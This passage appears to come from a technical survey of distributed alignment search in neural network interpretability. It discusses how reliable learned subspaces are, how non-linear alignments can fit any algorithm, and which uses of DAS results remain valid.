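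The two DAS runs have a cosine of 0.82, which is far above chance in 3,584 dimensions but corresponds to an angle of 35 degrees. If the difference between them is only noise, even a perfect probe would reach a cosine of only about 0.91 with one run. Two runs are too few to estimate this limit well. They also differed only in their starting point, and directions trained on different examples would probably agree less. Hindupur and colleagues trained their other DAS directions only once.

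Good agreement between restarts rules out one source of noise, but not bias. Tanyel and Ayvaz's argument implies that an objective that rewards large effects has a definite best direction, so restarts could all find that direction even if it exaggerates what the network does.

DAS can also fit the wrong variable. At the second number's position, a learned direction partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number, so Hindupur and colleagues used the first principal component there. When trained on 16 examples, one direction worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128 examples.

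They have evidence besides DAS for the directions they kept. They found an attention head that copies the first number to the second number's position, and 12 neurons in the next layers that compare the two. Freezing those neurons greatly weakened the effect of swapping the number directions. They still claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, since the model may have other ways of comparing numbers.

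### Allowing non-linear alignments

All the objections so far apply to flat subspaces. If a concept lies on a curve, a natural step is to let the alignment curve too. We can pass the activation through an invertible function φ, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to activation space. DAS is the special case in which φ is a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output has an activation that produces it. A flexible enough φ could then identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output, and return an activation that produces it. A perfect score would therefore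 be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the task of completing sentences with the right name. Using an invertible neural network as φ, they aligned an algorithm for the task almost perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer φ scored near 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear alignment approached a perfect score only at the end of training and followed the model's own performance more closely.

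In a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, linear alignments worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which could suggest where the network makes its comparisons. But non-linear alignments worked almost perfectly in every layer, so their results did not suggest a location.

Testing on new inputs helps. The non-linear alignment failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests that it had partly memorized them. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible φ should be. This strengthens the warning by Arad and colleagues about the non-linear extensions that beat DAS in the competition described earlier.

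Restricting alignments to linear ones reduces this problem but does not solve it. Linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and the excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found can arise with only one direction.

### Uses that survive

The objections don't affect the use of a learned subspace for control. If a swap reliably changes the birth year the network gives for new names without changing the country, we can use the swap to edit the output even if it works through a dormant pathway.

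Failures of DAS are also informative, often more so than its successes, because its objective rewards large effects and so biases it towards finding them. For example, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the components with the most least-squares weight and found no effective direction. A failed search is convincing only if the training was adequate. If swapping everything in the searched space still has a clear effect, the learned subspace may have too few dimensions.

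Researchers can also use DAS to decide where to look for a mechanism. Feucht and colleagues used the subspaces in the arithmetic study to find 28 neurons, which they then tested by silencing them. The evidence from silencing doesn't depend on how the subspace was trained, as long as the test could have failed.

Using a DAS direction as the standard for measuring angles is harder to defend. A low cosine between a probe and a cross-entropy DAS direction may only mean that the DAS direction lies between the displacement D and the gradient w. It is better to compare quantities of the same kind, a difference in means with the average D and a probe's weights with the average w.

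Emneby and colleagues used squared error for birth year, which should limit overshooting. But the target was the source's decade, and replacing the whole activation at layer 8 might not move the model's answer that far. Some of the 26.3-degree angle between the ridge and DAS directions could therefore come from the DAS objective, in which case the ridge direction might better describe what the model does.
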